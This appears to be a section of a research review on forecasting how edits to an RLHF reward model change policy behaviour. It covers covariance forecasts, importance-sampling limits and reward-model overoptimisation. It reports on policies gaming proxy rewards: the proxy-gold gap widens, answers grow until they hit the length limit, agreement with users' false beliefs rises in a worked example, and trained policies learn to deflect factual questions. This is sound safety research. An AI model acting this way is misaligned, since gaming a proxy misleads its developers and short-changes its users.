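The table lists the six edited reward models in order of their forecasts. The signs show whether the edit strengthened (+), weakened (−) or left alone (0) the preference for headers, lists, summaries and links. The changes are in standard deviations, relative to the placebo run. The gap was about 0.7 at the start.

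| Preferences changed | Forecast (covariance) | Change in gap, steps 20–30 | Change in gap, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + − + 0 | +0.009 | +0.023 | +0.070 |
| + − − + | +0.008 | +0.024 | +0.100 |
| + + + + | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| + + − 0 | +0.001 | −0.006 | +0.160 |
| − − − 0 | 0.000 | −0.008 | +0.106 |
| − + − + | −0.009 | −0.029 | +0.232 |

At steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six reward models accurately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for the gap and 0.89 for gold reward. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for the gap had fallen to −0.77. The last reward model in the table had the most favourable forecast but ended with the widest gap. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking at step 25 also had a correlation of −0.77 with the ranking at step 200.

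Nearly all of the late change was in gold reward, which fell by up to 0.22 standard deviations. The original proxy's scores moved by at most 0.02.

With only six edits, a correlation as strong as −0.77 in either direction would arise by chance about 10% of the time. But the late correlation was negative at all six starting checkpoints, and the reversal happened again in two repeats from three checkpoints each. When Wang and colleagues equalised the spread of the rewards, the correlation went from 1.00 early to −0.60 late. Under GRPO it went from 0.89 to −0.83. The repeats used the same six edits, so they show that the reversal is reproducible for these edits, but they don't show that it is common.

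This failure did not occur when Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model with one of three better ones. The forecast gave the right early direction for both the gap and gold reward in all nine combinations of the three reward models and three checkpoints. It also ranked the three reward models correctly, and their order was the same at step 200. For the best reward model, the forecast change in the gap was −0.065, and the gap narrowed by 0.10 early on and by 0.38 at step 200.

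Wang and colleagues point out that none of the three upgrades lowered the reward for headers, unlike two of the six edits. Another possible reason is that the forecasts for the upgrades were several times larger than those in the table, so later effects had to be larger to outweigh them. A random ordering of three would also be right one time in six.

### Thirteen earlier changes to the reward

The same method did well on 13 changes from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, in which Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of policy from its instruction-tuned starting point. Seven of the changes were random audits, four were length penalties, one used the lower of two proxies' scores, and one audited answers that two proxies scored very differently. An audit replaces an answer's proxy score with its gold score and subtracts a fine if the gap between the two is above a tolerance.

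Wang and colleagues made the forecast retrospectively, using 256 answers per prompt. Its correlation with the observed ranking of the gap was 0.91 at step 50, 0.97 at step 100 and 0.99 at step 150. For gold reward, the correlations at the same steps were only 0.28, 0.40 and 0.51.

The result for the gap is less impressive than it looks, because the direction of the effect follows from how an audit works. If audits happen with probability p and the fine is F times the excess, an audit changes an answer's reward on average by

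−p × (gap + F × part of the gap above the tolerance).

Answers with a wider gap always lose more, so the covariance with the gap must be negative. For the same p, a larger fine always gives a larger forecast, so part of the ranking could also be worked out without samples. The correlation was still 0.69 to 0.79 after Wang and colleagues subtracted the average for each type of change, but that subtraction would not remove an ordering by strength within each type.

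An audit's effect on quality is harder to predict this way. Across the seven audits, the correlation for gold reward was −0.50 at step 50 and −0.04 at step 150. A developer could have used the forecast to choose the audit that would narrow the gap most, but not the one that would improve the answers most.

### Terms that the linear formula leaves out

The linear covariance forecast assumes weak optimisation, and under stronger optimisation it can get even the direction of change wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief and half correct it. Every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing answers average 0.3, so the forecast is that agreement will fall, whatever the value of β.

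The tilted optimum depends on the average of exp(reward/β) in each group. When 1/β is 0.25, this average is 1.11 for agreeing answers and 1.13 for correcting ones, so agreement falls slightly. When 1/β is 1, the averages are 2.91 and 1.65, and agreement rises to 64%. Agreement changes from falling to rising at a 1/β of about 0.37.

| 1/β | Agreement at the tilted optimum | Linear forecast | With the next term |
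|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49.5% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 45.0% | 55.1% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 40.0% | 80.5% |

Shapira and colleagues prove that the opposite can also happen. If a few correcting answers score very high, agreement can rise under weak optimisation and fall under strong optimisation. The direction of change can also reverse under best-of-n. In the example, best-of-4 lowers agreement from 50% to 23%, because most agreeing answers score below any correction. Best-of-16 raises it to 56%, because at least one of the 16 draws is usually an agreeing answer that scores 3.

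The last column of the table adds the second term of the expansion:

change in f ≈ Cov(f, r)/β + Cov(f, (r − mean r)²)/(2β²).

The extra covariance is positive when answers with the behaviour have scores further from the average than other answers, in either direction. A developer can compute it from the same samples to check whether the two terms have opposite signs and similar sizes, which would make the linear forecast's direction unreliable. The second term gives the right direction at all three values of 1/β in the table, though not the right size.

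Nobody seems to have tested whether higher-order terms explain why the gap ranking reversed. They could, because the first-order effects of the six edits were close to zero and therefore easy to outweigh.

### When the samples run out

The reweighted forecast includes every term of the expansion, but only for answers that appear in the sample. In the agreement example, answers that score 3 make up 5% of the total, so a sample of 16 draws contains none of them 44% of the time. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 16 draws 85% of the time. If an answer had that probability on each of 200 prompts, the forecast would leave it out for about 170 of them.

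Even when the sample contains the important answers, a few of them may get most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of sampled answers when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single answer has all the weight.

Suppose the rewards follow a normal distribution, and write s for their standard deviation divided by β. In large samples, the effective sample size is then n × exp(−s²), while the tilted optimum is s²/2 nats from the starting policy. Therefore

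effective sample size ≈ n × exp(−2 × KL).

At a KL divergence of 1 nat from the starting policy, 16 samples have an effective sample size of about two, which falls to one at 1.4 nats. Sampling more prompts makes the average less noisy, but each prompt's forecast still depends on one or two answers and remains biased towards the starting policy.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved a less demanding rule, that reweighting needs roughly exp(KL) samples. The estimate is usually poor with fewer samples and usually good with many more. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two rules differ because the effective sample size depends on squared weights, so a few huge weights dominate it, whereas KL averages the logarithms of the weights.

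The rule gives only an order of magnitude. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) quotes the full theorem, under which exp(KL + t) samples give an average relative error of at most exp(−t/4) plus a term that depends on how much the weights vary. Reducing the first term to 5% requires t = 12, or about 160,000 times exp(KL) samples. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the theorem gives an upper limit on the error.

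Real training runs move policies much further from their starting point than either rule allows. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the Qwen policies were 112 and 119 nats from their starting point after 600 steps of RLOO, and the Llama policies were 179 and 261 nats away. Best-of-256 from the same starting policies reaches at most about 4.5 nats. PPO runs in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reached up to about 250 nats. Describing a policy 112 nats away would take more than 10⁴⁸ samples per prompt under the exp(KL) rule.

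The distance also builds up early. In a pilot run for *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the policy had moved more than 4 nats before the first scheduled evaluation, so Wang and colleagues repeated the pilot with an evaluation every ten steps.

The covariance forecast can still work at such distances because it doesn't reconstruct the trained policy and assumes only that a behaviour keeps moving in its initial direction. That was roughly true of headers, lists and length, which varied a lot in ordinary samples.

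A developer can't rely on the effective sample size to reveal that a high-scoring answer is missing from the sample. If none of 16 draws has an extreme score, their weights will be similar and the effective sample size will be close to its maximum of 16. The forecast will then look trustworthy even if it has missed the answer that training would amplify.

### Incentives that change during training

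A behaviour's covariance with reward changes as optimisation changes the policy. If the policy stays on the path of tilted optima, reweighting the starting samples can in principle predict this change. But a real network can leave that path, for example by giving kinds of answers it almost never gave before, and then no reweighting of the starting samples gives the current covariance.

Several findings by Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened in the runs where the ranking reversed. They estimated how much each of five features (headers, lists, summaries, links and length) added to the gap at the start, then used these values to predict how the observed changes in features would affect the gap. By step 200, the predicted change averaged −0.01 standard deviations across the six edits, but the gap had widened by 0.12. Something outside the five features had widened it, which explains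 how forecasts of formatting could succeed while forecasts of the gap failed.

The gap widened most under the edits that moved the policy furthest. Wang and colleagues measured how much further in KL each policy had moved than the placebo policy. This extra distance had a correlation of 0.89 with the late change in the gap, and of 0.77 both in the repeat with equal spreads and under GRPO. The two edits that weakened the preference for headers moved the policy furthest, and under them headers eventually fell 2.71 and 2.11 times as much as forecast.

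These explanations came after the results, so Wang and colleagues designed further runs to test them. The table shows the main predictions they fixed in advance. The last four are for the runs with equal and opposite changes in the reward for formatting, at three values of β.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| With equal reward spreads, the late ranking of the gap follows the forecast | Failed (correlation −0.60) |
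| Under GRPO, the ranking is right early and reversed late | Held |
| The policy travels further after a cut in the reward for formatting than after a rise | Held at all three values of β |
| Formatting overshoots the forecast after a cut and falls short after a rise | Partly held, clearly only at β = 0.02 |
| Gold reward falls more after a cut, in step with the extra distance | Failed (true at one value of β) |
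| The relative speed of the first responses to a cut and a rise matches the forecast | Failed (44% to 61% of the forecast ratio) |

The failure on gold reward matters most for the explanation. Policies moved further after a cut, but the extra distance did not reliably lower quality, so distance alone can't explain the reversal. Some smaller predictions also failed. For example, Wang and colleagues expected length growth to stop tracking the spread of rewards under GRPO, which divides out that spread, but length growth still tracked it.

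They also found no reliable way to predict which edits would move the policy furthest. Ranking the edits by the variance of the reward difference among the starting samples matched their ranking by distance almost perfectly in the main test (0.94), but not at all in the repeat with equal spreads (−0.09).

The most direct evidence comes from step 400, when Wang and colleagues drew samples and recomputed the covariance between formatting and the change in reward. After a rise in the reward for formatting at β = 0.02, the covariance was 0.68 times its starting value, about the same as under the placebo. After a cut at the same β, it was 2.08 times its starting value, so the incentive to remove formatting had roughly doubled. After a cut at β = 0.005, it was −2.06 times its starting value. The reward model built to discourage formatting now rewarded it more than the placebo did, on answers that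 had become 110 to 170 tokens longer than the placebo's. The sign changed at all three checkpoints, and Wang and colleagues don't know why.

This analysis was exploratory because the researchers proposed it after seeing how the runs had ended, though they wrote down their criteria before drawing the samples. It covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show when the covariance changed or whether the change caused the overshoot.

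At the smallest β, 0.00125, the forecast failed completely after a cut. The policy first added a little formatting, but after about 150 steps it began removing it quickly while its answers grew longer. By the end, every answer reached the 1,024-token limit, and gold reward was 0.48 standard deviations below the placebo's.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the incentive for another behaviour, inventing facts, may have changed during training. Wang and colleagues asked models about studies, laws and novels that don't exist. The Qwen starting policy made up details 83% of the time, and the Llama reward model gave these inventions the same average score as honest admissions of uncertainty. A forecaster using those scores would have predicted little or no change. But after 600 steps of training against that reward model, the policy made up details only 17% of the time, and the reward model scored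 inventions about half a standard deviation lower than admissions of uncertainty.

With the Llama starting policy, the same reward model scored inventions 0.56 standard deviations higher at the start, yet their share fell from 95% to 30%. These average scores compare answers to different questions. Such questions were also rare in the training prompts, so the fall may have spread from training on other prompts. Both policies also learned to deflect ordinary factual questions, usually by explaining how to look up the answer.

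Simple forecasts sometimes succeeded at this distance. Both reward models gave similar scores to answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion and answers that didn't, and the tendency to follow such suggestions barely changed in any of the runs.

Even settings chosen from early training results can stop working later in training. Wang and colleagues chose a length penalty that kept answers at 230 tokens after 150 steps, close to the original 240. After 600 steps with the same penalty, answers averaged 152 tokens.

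### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

A forecast can be right about the proxy reward but wrong about quality, because reward models become less accurate as answers move further from their training data. Suppose readers prefer longer answers up to 500 tokens and shorter ones after that, but the starting policy rarely writes more than 400. A reward model that scores longer answers higher will fit the human comparisons well, but it will still give longer answers higher scores after training has pushed them past 500 tokens. Gold scores for the starting samples would not reveal the problem, because longer answers are better within that sample.

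Ackermann and colleagues show that more comparisons from the starting policy don't solve this. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, unlimited data gives the best fit to the starting policy's answers, which is generally not the best fit to a later policy's answers. In a toy task with two-dimensional actions instead of text, the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs from the current policy fell quickly during PPO, while the true reward rose at first and then declined.

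Their evidence from language models is less direct. They paused PPO and retrained the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy was more likely to write. When Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts, a stronger reward model scored its summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time after PPO with two rounds of retraining. The method also beat ordinary training in the five other combinations of model and task, using GRPO as the baseline for the largest model and PPO for the rest.

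Much of this gain may not come from a more accurate reward model. After each pause, Ackermann and colleagues also began measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. In a test with one random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The retrained reward model accounts for about a third of the improvement. No run retrained it with equal weights, so some of that third could come from retraining itself rather than the weighting.

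The weights also let a few comparisons dominate, as in a reweighted forecast, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. A comparison that had become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely then counted only about 10% more than one whose likelihood had not changed.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* shows more directly how proxy and gold rewards diverge. The training data for its reward models included answers from both starting policies. The table gives the share of the rise in proxy reward that was not matched by a rise in gold reward. A negative share means gold reward rose more than proxy reward.

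| Policy and reward model | Best-of-n at 4 nats | RLOO at 4 nats | RLOO after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward model | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward model | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward model | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama policy, Llama reward model | 34% | 17% | 66% |

Best-of-n correctly predicted that the Llama policies would have the larger unmatched shares, but it underestimated all four shares. Early results can be misleading. In the second row, gold reward had risen more than proxy reward at 4 nats, but by the end of the run 43% of the proxy gain was not matched by gold reward. The gap grew mainly because quality stopped improving, not because it collapsed. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while proxy reward kept rising.

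Better reward models reduce the problem. With best-of-64, the average unmatched share fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000. This may also have helped the forecasts for the three upgrades, which were trained on far more comparisons than the reward model they replaced.

### Recomputing the forecast during training

Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the forecast at a checkpoint, which addresses some of these causes better than others. New samples contain the policy's current answers, so they show how incentives have changed. Each forecast also covers a shorter stretch of training, which makes the linear formula more accurate and reduces the number of samples needed.

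New samples don't make the reward model more accurate, but their gold scores can show where it is wrong. In the length example, samples taken once answers had passed 500 tokens would show gold reward falling with length while proxy reward kept rising. This works only if the stronger judge remains accurate on the new answers.

A new sample of 3,200 answers is about as many as six training steps generate in Wang and colleagues' setup, which used 512 per step. Drawing a new sample every 30 steps would add about a fifth to the number of answers generated. Developers could generate fewer new answers by reusing those already scored during training, but they would still need scores from the other reward model and the gold judge.

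But recomputing gives up much of the original advantage, because the developer has to start training to get the new samples. Comparing six edits would take six partial runs. Samples from a single placebo run would not be enough, because the incentive to remove formatting doubled only in the policies trained with the cut.

The remedy is also untested as a forecast, because Wang and colleagues recomputed covariances at step 400, when the runs had ended and there was no later behaviour to compare them with. A proper test would be to recompute the covariance of the gap at step 50 or 100 and check whether it predicted the ranking at step 200.

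Updating the reward model as well, as Ackermann and colleagues did, would address its loss of accuracy more directly. Two rounds of retraining increased the total time from 549 to 653 minutes. But retraining after every 10,000 answers gave worse summaries than retraining after every 100,000, possibly because PPO's value function restarted each time.
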